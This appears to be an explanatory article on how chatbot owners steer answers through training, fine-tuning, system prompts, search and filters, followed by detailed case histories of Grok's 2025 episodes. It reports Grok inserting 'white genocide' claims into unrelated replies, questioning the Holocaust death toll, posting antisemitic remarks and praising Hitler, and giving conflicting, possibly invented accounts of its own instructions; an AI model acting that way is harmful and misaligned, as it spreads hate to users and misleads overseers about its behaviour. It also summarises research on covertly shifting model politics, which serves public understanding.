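# Owner-steered chatbots and the question of who controls AI

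## How an owner can change what a chatbot says

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of writing will continue. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chatbots, and each has an owner, the company that builds it, pays for it and decides how it should behave. Owner steering is a deliberate change by that company, or by a state with authority over it, that pushes the chatbot's answers towards chosen views. In 2024 and 2025, three chatbots gave answers that looked like the result of owner steering: Google's Gemini, the Chinese firm DeepSeek's chatbot, and Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI.

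Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter chatbot, posted racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. In 2023, Bing's "Sydney" threatened users and professed love to a reporter. Commentators widely discussed both as machines misbehaving. They asked whether Microsoft could control its chatbots, and hardly anyone thought Microsoft had wanted those answers. With Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, people suspected that somebody had wanted the chatbots' answers, or something close to them, and asked who controls the machine.

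An owner can change what a chatbot says at five points: the training data, the fine-tuning, the system prompt, the search results that the software feeds to the model, and the filters on the output. The first two change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The other three leave the weights alone and change what the model reads or what users see of its output. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, notes that the weights stay fixed while people use the product, so the same model can behave differently depending on how a company sets it up. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, observe that training text changes slowly, tuning less slowly, and system prompts as soon as somebody wants them to.

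### Training data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the company gathers trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next token. An owner who wanted the model to have a different outlook could add documents, remove them, or show some of them to the model more often.

Changing a chatbot's answers through training is too slow for an owner to fix one overnight. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of training an open model with 32 billion weights, which is small by the standards of the leading companies. Pretraining took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 specialised chips, and everything after it took about nine. The whole run cost $2.75 million by the paper's estimate.

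A cheaper variant is to take a finished model and pretrain it a little more. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, using newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese beforehand, so the same number of articles would probably have less effect on a large commercial model.

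Owners can steer a chatbot only imprecisely, partly because they do not fully know what is in its training data. The same researchers searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, a public collection of web text used for training, and matched 1.64% of its documents to state-scripted or state-curated news. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to about 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other sites, so a simple list of banned sites would miss them. A government can therefore influence a model that it neither owns nor regulates, and the model's owner may never have chosen the result.

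Outsiders can see almost nothing of this layer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year and that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Waight and colleagues had to infer what commercial models had been trained on by giving them the first half of distinctive state-media phrases and counting how often they supplied the rest.

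### Fine-tuning

A freshly pretrained model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples or ratings, turns it into an assistant. In one common form, people write example answers for the model to imitate. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training makes the preferred sort more likely. Both change the model's weights, and so its behaviour in every conversation. Lin argues that there is no neutral model beneath the politeness or politics that fine-tuning adds, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and because the model had already picked up the slant of its sources during pretraining.

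A company that has the model can change what it says in days, or less for a small adjustment. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes "RightWingGPT", which its author made by training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 snippets of text through a service open to any paying customer. The paper describes the compute as modest and the data as small. Two years later, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) shifted the politics of GPT-4.1 with only 50 to 200 examples.

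The researchers wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose that passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The model trained on the right-leaning answers also moved right on criminal justice, the environment, and even everyday matters such as holidays and food. When asked open questions about various groups of people, it made extreme statements in 28% of its answers, while the original model made none. Training on the "balanced" answers also moved the model to the right. The model's score on a standard arithmetic test changed by no more than a percentage point, so a company that checked only for lost ability would not have noticed the political shift.

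A company would normally mix such examples with much other material, and the researchers report that the effect persisted when they did so. It resembles emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, except that the examples here were respectable. Fine-tuning is cheap, but an owner who uses it to change a chatbot's view on taxes may cause several other changes as well.

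A fine-tuned slant is also hard to detect from outside, since it may amount to an extra caveat for one side or closer scrutiny of the other side's claims. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) points out that each of these choices is defensible alone and that the pattern appears only across many answers. A user reading one answer is unlikely to notice it. Someone who asks the chatbot hundreds of matched questions is more likely to, though the answers alone will not show whether the owner intended the slant.

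### The system prompt

The system prompt is text, usually unseen by the user, that the operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. It may set a tone, forbid some subjects or supply today's date. It can be very long. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions a 17,000-word prompt for Claude, full of small patches for problems found after release. A model can also have several prompts at once. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which the model's developer writes one set of instructions and a business that builds on the model adds another, and neither can necessarily read the other's. Developers train their models to give all these instructions priority over what the user types.

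Editing the system prompt, a text file, changes what a chatbot says more for the effort than any other method, and the change takes effect in the next conversation. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models a 70-item political quiz under twelve system prompts, each describing an ideological character, and once more without a character. The choice of prompt explained about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The researchers acknowledge that the figures for prompts are high partly because they chose prompts to cover the political range. They add, fairly, that the test would still have revealed any models that resisted the prompts, and it found none. But the prompts were 70 to 250 words long, the answers were forced choices on a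 five-point scale, and the study could not detect side effects on other subjects.

To see how those side effects can arise, suppose someone at a company adds one line to the system prompt of its general-purpose chatbot: "A flat tax is the fairest tax, and you should not be afraid to say so." A user then asks how many home runs a certain player hit last season. The software joins the whole system prompt and the question into a single text, without checking whether the new line has anything to do with baseball. The model then computes what is likely to come next given all of that text.

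Let *s* be the old system prompt, *x* the user's question and *y* an answer. Before the edit, the model draws its answer from the probabilities P(*y* | *s*, *x*). Adding the line *i* replaces these with P(*y* | *s* + *i*, *x*) for every *x*, so an instruction about tax is part of the model's input even when the user asks about baseball or a rash.

The baseball answer will usually stay the same, because the model has learned to ignore irrelevant instructions. But it has also learned that text in this position matters, and "you should not be afraid to say so" sounds somewhat like encouragement to raise the subject. If one baseball answer in 500 now drifts into tax policy, an employee who tries fifty questions before releasing the change will miss the problem about nine times in ten. With a million such conversations a day, 2,000 people would get comments on tax policy they didn't ask for. Rewording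 the line ("only when the user asks about taxes") should help, but the model still has to process the line and determine whether the condition holds every time.

Something similar apparently happened to Grok in May 2025. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that Grok answered a question about a baseball player's statistics and then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa.

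The prompt is written in plain language, so anyone who could see it could judge it. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, report that most providers keep their prompts confidential and tell the model not to reveal them, though some have begun to publish at least part of them. Asking the chatbot for its instructions is unreliable because it may refuse or make something up.

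### Search results

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The software adds passages from the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model reads both before writing its answer. An owner can therefore steer the answers by choosing the search engine, ranking some sources higher, or leaving others out.

Excluding a site can be nearly as quick as editing a prompt, although building a search index from scratch is expensive. Choosing between existing engines also has a political effect. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that Google tended towards centrist sources and returned more factually reliable ones than Bing did. The owner's choice of sources is only one influence on what the model reads, because the user's wording also matters. In the same study, right-leaning queries brought back more partisan sources on every engine.

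This sort of steering affects fewer unrelated answers than a line in the system prompt does. If the flat-tax enthusiast instead ranks a think tank's website higher, the software will seldom retrieve it for questions about home runs. But the owner has not written the pages, and the model may disagree with them because of what it learned in training. Many chatbots list their sources, so the user can often see part of what happened, but the list leaves out the pages that the software passed over.

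### Filters on the output

Finally, an owner can filter the model's answer while it is being written or afterwards. A separate program scans the text and stops it, deletes it or replaces it with a stock reply. Some filters also scan the user's question. According to Lin, DeepSeek's official app relies partly on such filters, which run on the company's servers and interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

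A filter that looks for particular words is inexpensive, and an owner can extend it in minutes. It leaves the rest of the chatbot's behaviour alone, so an answer about baseball won't change unless it happens to contain a filtered word, such as a player's surname. But a filter is mainly useful for suppressing content. It can remove an argument against the flat tax but can't write a persuasive one in favour, so an owner who wants the chatbot to promote a position will want one of the other layers.

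Filters can also be conspicuous, as when a user watches half an answer vanish from the screen. A refusal is harder to interpret, because it may come from a filter or from the model's training. Where a company has published the weights, as DeepSeek has, outsiders can run the model without the company's filters and compare the results. Lin notes that outsiders can't distinguish filtering from training in models whose weights are secret.

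### Three questions about control

When people say that an owner controls a chatbot, they may mean that someone can direct it at all, by changing its answers, correcting it or switching it off. They may mean that the owner gets exactly the change he or she wanted. Or they may be talking about who is in charge and whether that person is accountable to anyone.

The flat-tax line shows that whether a chatbot can be steered, how precisely, and by whom are separate questions. Someone can steer this one, since deleting that line ends the lectures. But the steering is imprecise, because the lectures also reached baseball fans, whom nobody meant to target. Whoever can edit the file is in charge, which could be the chief executive or an engineer, and an outsider can't tell which from how easy the edit is.

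Loss of control means that nobody can reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, and nothing in the flat-tax story comes close to that. Steerability means how reliably an owner can get the intended change in a model's behaviour without unintended ones.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. The tax lecture in reply to a baseball question is a trivial example, and the company can end it in a minute, so misalignment does not imply loss of control. If the chatbot praised the flat tax only to people who asked about taxes, it would be doing what its operator wanted and would not be misaligned by this definition, however much its users might object. The definition is hard to apply when one employee adds the line without the others' knowledge, because the developers then have no single intention for the model to depart from.

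Power concentration, which is part of the question of who is in charge, is the gathering of political, military or economic power in a few hands, here with the help of AI. One flat-tax chatbot among dozens of rivals contributes very little to it. The same change to a chatbot from which most people in a country get their news would contribute much more, and would be most effective if the model never raised taxes in unrelated conversations, such as one about baseball.

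## Grok in February and May 2025

### The February instruction

In February 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 3, somebody added a line similar to the flat-tax one to its system prompt, telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Musk was an adviser to President Trump at the time, and Grok had been naming both men when people asked who spread the most misinformation on X, the social network Musk also owns. The technology site VentureBeat reported that a user posting as Wyatt Walls had found the line and published screenshots.

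Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, did not dispute the screenshots. He blamed a new employee from OpenAI who, he said, "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had made the change without asking him. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that he called the change unapproved. Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025) reports that he insisted Musk had nothing to do with it. xAI then removed the line.

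Babuschkin's confirmation establishes that the line existed, but only his word supports his account of who added it, and he had an obvious interest in giving that account. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. If Babuschkin was telling the truth, a recent hire had rewritten the instructions for the company's main product, and no second person had to approve the change.

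The line worked only partly. Walls soon got Grok to criticise Musk and Trump anyway, with a good deal of swearing. Removing the line did not fully restore the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed since the reversal. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other hidden control, but an ordinary model update or different search results could also have had this effect. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose its other controls as well.

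### 14 May 2025, hour by hour

Grok has its own website and an account on X. Anyone who tags the account under a post gets a public answer, and Grok can draw on other people's posts to write it. The May episode took place on X, so thousands of people could watch it.

The subject was already in the news. That week the Trump administration brought a group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees, and on Monday 12 May Trump spoke of a "genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who grew up there, had promoted the idea of a "white genocide" for years. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About 'White Genocide'* (2025) explains that there has never been good evidence for it. Some killers of white farmers have had racial motives, but such crimes are not a disproportionate share of murders in a very violent country. Grok had generally given similar answers. In March, when Musk wrote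 that a major South African party was promoting white genocide, Grok called his claims "inaccurate" and "misleading."

On Tuesday 13 May, Musk shared a video of a road lined with white crosses, each supposedly standing for a murdered white farmer, and wrote "So many crosses." When users asked Grok whether the claim was true, it answered that the crosses commemorated murdered farmers of every race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* describes this exchange, in which the chatbot contradicted a post its owner had endorsed hours earlier.

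xAI said that someone changed the prompt for Grok's account on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Over the next hours, Grok brought up South Africa when asked about a piglet, the HBO streaming service, Linux software and a wrestling match. It explained white genocide in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a character from *Star Wars*. When users complained that an answer was off-topic, Grok sometimes apologised and then returned to South Africa. Aric Toler, a reporter at *The New York Times*, was among the first to point out the pattern.

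Most of the replies that reporters copied down did not assert that a genocide was happening. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was highly controversial, then set out the case made by those who believe it. In the baseball answer that 404 Media reported, Grok added that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide. Hedged replies to unrelated posts were a poor way to spread Musk's view.

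The replies stopped later that day, though accounts differ on when. The Atlantic has Grok back to normal by the afternoon, while 404 Media describes it as obsessed with South Africa "all afternoon." The two may have been using different time zones. Somebody also deleted many of the replies, and xAI has not said who. This makes the day harder to reconstruct, because much of the evidence survives only as screenshots and quotations in the press.

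xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Musk went on posting about South Africa on Thursday, including a documentary by a white nationalist group, without mentioning Grok's behaviour. Late that evening xAI published a short statement. It said that "an unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic," which violated its policies and values. It also said that someone had circumvented its existing code review, the step at which a second person checks a change before it takes effect. The company promised tighter checks on employees and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the first of them appeared there the same day.

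VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces most of xAI's statement, which contains no name and little technical detail. Newsday (2025) reports that "an employee" made the change, but in the sentences it quotes, xAI says only that someone altered the prompt and that the company would make it harder for employees to do so. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company did not say what had happened to the people involved.

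### The Holocaust replies

On 15 May, a day after the prompt change, Grok answered a question about the Holocaust by saying it was sceptical of the figure of six million murdered Jews. It attributed the number to "mainstream" sources and said that people can manipulate numbers for political ends. In the same answer, it called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned genocide.

More than 24 hours later, Grok's account on X blamed the reply on the unauthorized change of 14 May, which it said had caused it "to question mainstream narratives." Some articles, such as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, attributed this explanation to xAI. But The Decoder noted on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the change and the reply were linked, and the wording quoted in the press came from Grok's own replies. Mediaite's *Elon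 Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes one that Grok wrote in response to a user who asked why it was sceptical. By then Grok could have found xAI's public statement and the many news stories about it. In another reply, quoted by Futurism (2025), Grok blamed "a rogue employee's action," a phrase from the press coverage, not from xAI's statement. In a different reply, it defended its original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical."

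The dates also fit poorly with the unauthorized change as the cause. Grok stopped talking about South Africa on Wednesday, presumably because xAI had restored the old prompt, but it questioned the death toll on Thursday. xAI gave an approximate time for the change but none for the repair, so part of the altered prompt may have lasted longer. A simpler possibility is that Grok was applying its approved instructions to a subject xAI had not thought about. Newsday found these lines in the instructions xAI put on GitHub that Thursday: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Nobody has shown that this happened, but if those lines were in force when the user asked about the Holocaust, they would explain Grok's use of the word "mainstream" at least as well as the unauthorized change does. By 21 May, Grok was again answering questions about the Holocaust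 from ordinary academic sources.

### The prompt that Grok recited

People looking for the contents of the changed prompt often turned to a text that Grok had produced for Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and *New York Times* columnist. The text, which Grok presented as a verbatim copy of its instructions, directed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, acknowledge that the issue was complex, and make sure this perspective appeared in its answers "even if the query is unrelated."

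The text matches Grok's behaviour that Wednesday almost perfectly, but it is weak evidence because a chatbot may invent instructions when a user asks to see them. Grok could have based such an invention on posts on X, where many people were guessing that someone had told it to talk about white genocide. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* points out that in one such conversation Grok cited users' posts and media reports as its evidence of tampering. Tufekci herself warned that the text might be a hallucination, meaning a confident invention.

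Grok also gave conflicting accounts of its instructions. It volunteered to one user that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real." Engadget reports that when CNBC asked whether its makers had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok said no. A reader of the newsletter The Present Age (2025) pasted a later answer into a comment, in which Grok denied any instruction and blamed an "over-weighted" portion of its training data. The pasted answer may not be genuine, but the first two accounts conflict without it.

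Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought that the words Grok recited were invented but that the story behind them was roughly right. He suggested that a second program, hidden from users, searched the web and X and wrote a short "Post Analysis" that Grok read along with the question. In his theory, somebody had instructed this second program, and Grok's own system prompt might not have mentioned South Africa at all. This fits one reply rather well. When a user asked who was sitting next to the actor Timothée Chalamet at a basketball game, Grok answered that the post "discusses South African politics," apparently because it had read a false description of the post. But Fraser relied partly on Grok's own references to a Post Analysis, so his theory shares some of the weakness of the text he was trying to explain. xAI later mentioned only the "prompt" of its "response bot," which sounds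 like a simple edit to Grok's prompt but could also fit Fraser's theory.

The exact wording matters because of the phrase "even if the query is unrelated." If the phrase is genuine, Grok was following instructions when it posted the lecture under the piglet. If Grok made it up, whoever made the change may have wanted a different answer only to questions about South Africa, with the rest a side effect like the one the flat-tax line produced. Babuschkin confirmed what the February instruction was, but in May xAI confirmed that there had been an instruction without publishing it.

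### Three explanations

Three explanations of the May episode are worth testing, and each would tend to leave different traces. The first is that Musk, or someone speaking for him, asked for the change. The second is that an employee made it without permission, perhaps to please Musk, out of conviction, or to embarrass him. The third is that nobody intended the change. Grok might have absorbed the subject from posts on X, which The Atlantic raised as a possibility before xAI's statement, or picked it up in training meant for something else.

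| | Owner's instruction | Rogue employee's edit | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Sudden, soon after the subject has caught Musk's attention | Sudden, at any hour when someone with access is working | Gradual if it comes from posts on X, or sudden with a new version of the model |
| Wording | The same few points, leaning Musk's way | Much the same, or a caricature if the aim is sabotage | Varied, depending on which posts Grok has read |
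| Relevance | Confined to South Africa, unless the edit is careless | The same, or everywhere if the aim is sabotage | Mostly in conversations near the subject |
| Repair | Quick to carry out, though staff may need Musk's consent | Quick, as soon as a colleague finds the edit | Slow, unless xAI can go back to an earlier model |

The idea that Grok drifted in response to posts on X fits the timing poorly. Posts about white South Africans had been multiplying since at least Monday, when Trump made his remark, but on Tuesday Grok was still correcting the claim about the crosses. If those posts had been influencing Grok, its answers should have changed gradually.

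Golbeck noticed that Grok kept making nearly identical points, although a chatbot's answers normally vary because the software picks each word partly at random. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response. That is a little strong, since the sentences differed from one reply to the next. But if the same extra text accompanied every question, one would expect similar answers even to very different questions.

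Before xAI had commented, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that changing a model's weights to alter its view of one subject is slow work and would mainly affect questions related to that subject. Answers that ignored the question suggested to him that someone had hurriedly added text to the system prompt. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the system prompt first, but said that careless fine-tuning could make a model apply a new pattern everywhere, which could also produce lectures about South Africa under pictures of dogs. A quick repair doesn't rule out fine-tuning, because a company that keeps the previous version of a model can restore it.

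xAI's statement does exclude it, if the statement is true. One half of it deserves more trust than the other. The company admitted that someone had directed Grok to give a particular political answer, which was embarrassing for a product that Musk advertised as "maximally truth-seeking," and a technical glitch would have been an easier story to tell. The admission also agrees with what Guzdial and Riedl had already worked out from the outside. The word "unauthorized" is a different matter. It was convenient for xAI, and no outsider could check it. So drift is very unlikely as an explanation of how the episode began, though it may be partly right about how far the replies spread, since quite possibly nobody ordered a lecture about piglets.

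Choosing between the owner and a rogue employee is much harder, because most of the evidence is about equally likely under both explanations. Musk had a motive on the night of 13 May, after Grok undercut a post he had shared, but an employee who wanted to please him had the same motive, as Gizmodo acknowledges. The hour of the change proves little, since it was the middle of the night in California but 1:15 in the afternoon in Qatar, and Musk was travelling with Trump in the Middle East. He also would not have needed to edit the file himself.

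The quick reversal slightly favours the rogue-employee explanation, since staff might hesitate to undo something the owner had asked for. But the replies had become a public joke by then, and Musk could have wanted them gone as much as anyone. His record suggests that he could have been behind the change. Gizmodo recalls that in 2023, after a post by President Biden drew a larger audience than his own, Musk had engineers change Twitter's algorithm, and users' feeds filled with his posts. Yet Grok had also contradicted Musk about South Africa in March, and no comparable episode followed. The February incident could support either explanation, because an xAI employee really could make such a change alone if Babuschkin's story was true, but if it was a cover story, xAI had already falsely blamed an employee once before May.

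The two explanations overlap. xAI said that the change violated its policies and circumvented code review. Both would also be true if Musk had messaged an engineer at three in the morning asking for the change, and the engineer had edited the prompt without waiting for a reviewer. The change would then be "unauthorized" because it skipped the procedure, even though Musk had asked for it.

### Who ordered the change

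The evidence is strong that somebody changed Grok's prompt on 14 May and that the change concerned a political topic, since xAI admitted it and outside experts agreed. It is not known who made the change or whether anyone asked for it. If Musk asked for it, this was owner steering, done badly. If an employee acted alone, it was not owner steering, and xAI's problem was that it could not control its own staff. In either case, users would have seen the same replies about white genocide under unrelated posts, such as a baseball score.

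No known testimony, court filing or news report names the person who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025. The closest so far is a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who led work on tools for training Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the suit in June 2026. Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for complaining about safety. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, his complaint about Grok's political outbursts centres on an episode in July 2025, and as reported it does not identify who edited the prompt in May.

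Kim alleges in the lawsuit that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and his supervisor, repeatedly overrode Musk's directives on safety, and that Musk once had to step in. These are claims by a dismissed employee, and neither xAI nor its co-defendant SpaceX, another Musk company, had commented when the report appeared. If they are true, senior people at xAI sometimes did things Musk had told them not to do, so we can't safely infer that Musk asked for what Grok said in May.

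## Grok in July 2025

### From the announcement to the shutdown

The July episode that Kim complained about began on Friday 4 July, when Musk wrote that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He had been complaining for weeks that Grok repeated the mainstream press. The Daily Dot reports that the strange replies users later collected went back to 5 July.

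On Sunday evening, xAI added several lines to the system prompt it had been publishing since May. According to The Verge's report, *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, Grok was to answer questions about current events by looking for "diverse sources representing all parties" and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased," without repeating this to the user. Its answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect," provided these were "well substantiated." The Verge added that xAI could have made other, unpublished changes.

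By Tuesday morning, users were complaining that Grok had moved to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A conservative owner might well want that answer. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs people about AI, blamed the new prompt, which he considered more aggressive than the one from May. Another user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. According to *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*, Grok said yes, adding that Jewish executives dominated the major studios and that critics believed this made films more progressive. This answer repeats an old antisemitic theme in an encyclopedic tone.

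Grok's replies on Tuesday 8 July were far worse. Czopek (2025), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traces them to a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists." Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism" and added "every damn time," a phrase from an antisemitic meme. A user asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When someone asked why, it wrote approvingly about rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler."

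xAI switched off Grok's account on X at about 3:13 that afternoon, Pacific time. Shortly before, Grok had described its posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration." Some 45 minutes after the shutdown, the account announced that it was removing the posts and that xAI had taken steps against hate speech. The bot was off by then, so presumably a person wrote the second message. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI also deleted the "politically incorrect" line that Tuesday.

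As in May, much of the evidence survives only in screenshots, which people took because the replies were shocking. The screenshots show what Grok could produce that day, but they can't be used to estimate how often it produced such replies.

### xAI's explanation

Grok's account posted nothing until the early hours of Saturday 12 July, when xAI turned it back on and used it to publish an apology. The company had answered the May episode with a few sentences, but this time it gave a technical history. The full history is in xAI's statement, reposted as *Groks instructies* (2025).

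According to xAI, the fault came from an update to part of the software that assembles Grok's input on X, not from the model or the prompt that the company had published. The update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, accidentally added old instructions that programmers had retired but not deleted. It remained active for 16 hours, until the shutdown.

The old instructions called Grok a "maximally based and truth seeking AI." *Based* is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects, and it is mostly a compliment on the right. They also included the lines about being "extremely skeptical" and not deferring to mainstream authority, which Newsday had found in the published prompt in May. To find out which lines mattered, xAI ran what engineers call ablations, taking parts of the text away and checking whether the bad replies stopped. It blamed three lines:

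- Grok should speak bluntly and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct."
- It should pick up the tone and context of a post and match them in its answer.
- It should answer "just like a human," hold the reader's interest, and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

Suppose a user writes something bitter about Jews and tags Grok. A chatbot trained as an assistant would normally disagree or decline. But the second line is an instruction to match the tone of the post, the third favors a lively answer over a cautious one, and the first removes a reason for holding back. Grok's agreement then becomes part of the thread, and when the next user tags it, the model matches both the original post and its own reply. xAI said this reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought to the thread, "including any hate speech."

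Considerable evidence supports this account. The 16 hours include all of 8 July up to the shutdown, the period when the worst replies appeared. xAI also said that no other service using its models was affected, as one would expect if the fault lay in software that only the X account used. Gold confirms in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that people could still talk to Grok in its private tab while the public account was frozen.

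But xAI's explanation starts too late, since some of the odd replies dated from 5 July, more than two days before the faulty update. The answer about Democrats also fits the lines xAI had added on Sunday at least as well as it fits the old ones. xAI mentioned neither the early replies nor the Sunday lines in its statement, although it had deleted one of those lines on the day of the crisis.

The ablations don't rule out the Sunday lines as a cause either. If the bad replies stop when engineers remove a line, the replies depended on that line, but they may have depended on other things too. Grok had presumably run on the old instructions before xAI retired them, and Czopek's list of its scandals earlier in 2025 contains no praise of Hitler, so something else had probably changed since then. The change could have been in the model itself or in the new lines about media bias and political incorrectness,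 in which xAI told Grok to distrust the sources most likely to contradict an antisemitic post.

Simon Willison, an independent programmer and AI researcher, at first suspected the Sunday lines. His *14 posts tagged “grok”* records that after the apology he searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about not being afraid to offend people and did not find it. xAI had promised in May to let the public read Grok's instructions, but by its own account it ran Grok for 16 hours in July on instructions that included at least one line the public had never seen.

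Willison also relays an objection from fellow programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame any system prompt. Bicking argued that a small edit can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so if one was enough for Grok, xAI must have been careless about safety in training it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models learn first from unfiltered internet text and don't precisely understand their prompts. On this view, the antisemitism was already in the model, the instructions made it more likely to come out, and xAI had not trained the model well enough to prevent that.

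The company's safeguards also performed poorly. xAI says it tests changes to Grok's special prompt against the range of users on X before releasing them. Either those tests did not cover the faulty update or they missed the problem. After May, xAI had promised to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, yet it noticed the bad replies only on Tuesday morning and left the bot running until mid-afternoon.

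### Whether users manipulated Grok

Musk had given a shorter explanation on 9 July, the day after the shutdown, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated." PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he later blamed a "system prompt regression." A regression is an update that makes working software worse. Both remarks place much of the responsibility on users.

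This is fair for some of the replies. The question about which historical figure could deal with "this problem" was leading, and by Tuesday afternoon many people were trying to get bad answers. Still, a chatbot that recommends Hitler to anyone who hints at it has a serious defect.

The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, he argued on Bluesky that Grok had raised antisemitic themes unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) likewise says that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. The "Steinberg" reply seems to be an example. The troll's hateful post targeted dead white children, and Grok added the remark about Jewish surnames.

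Johnston's objection weakens Musk's explanation more than xAI's. If Grok was only complying with users, somebody must have asked it for antisemitism. Under xAI's explanation, Grok could have said something offensive because its instructions told it to be engaging and unafraid, even if no user had manipulated it or said the same thing first in the thread. But xAI wrote those instructions, which makes the episode harder to treat as abuse by outsiders.

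### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on the evening of 9 July, while Grok's account on X was still frozen. It is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the app shows users a summary of those steps along with any searches the model makes. Within a day or so, users noticed that some of the searches were for Elon Musk's opinions.

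Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions* credits the discovery to Jeremy Howard, a data scientist. He asked Grok whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer. The app displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views." The model consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel."

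In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a subscription to check this and getting the same behaviour on his first attempt, when he asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The summary began with a note that Grok had no personal opinions, then showed a web search for Musk's stance and a search of X restricted to Musk's account, with the comment that his stance "could provide context, given his influence." Grok again answered "Israel."

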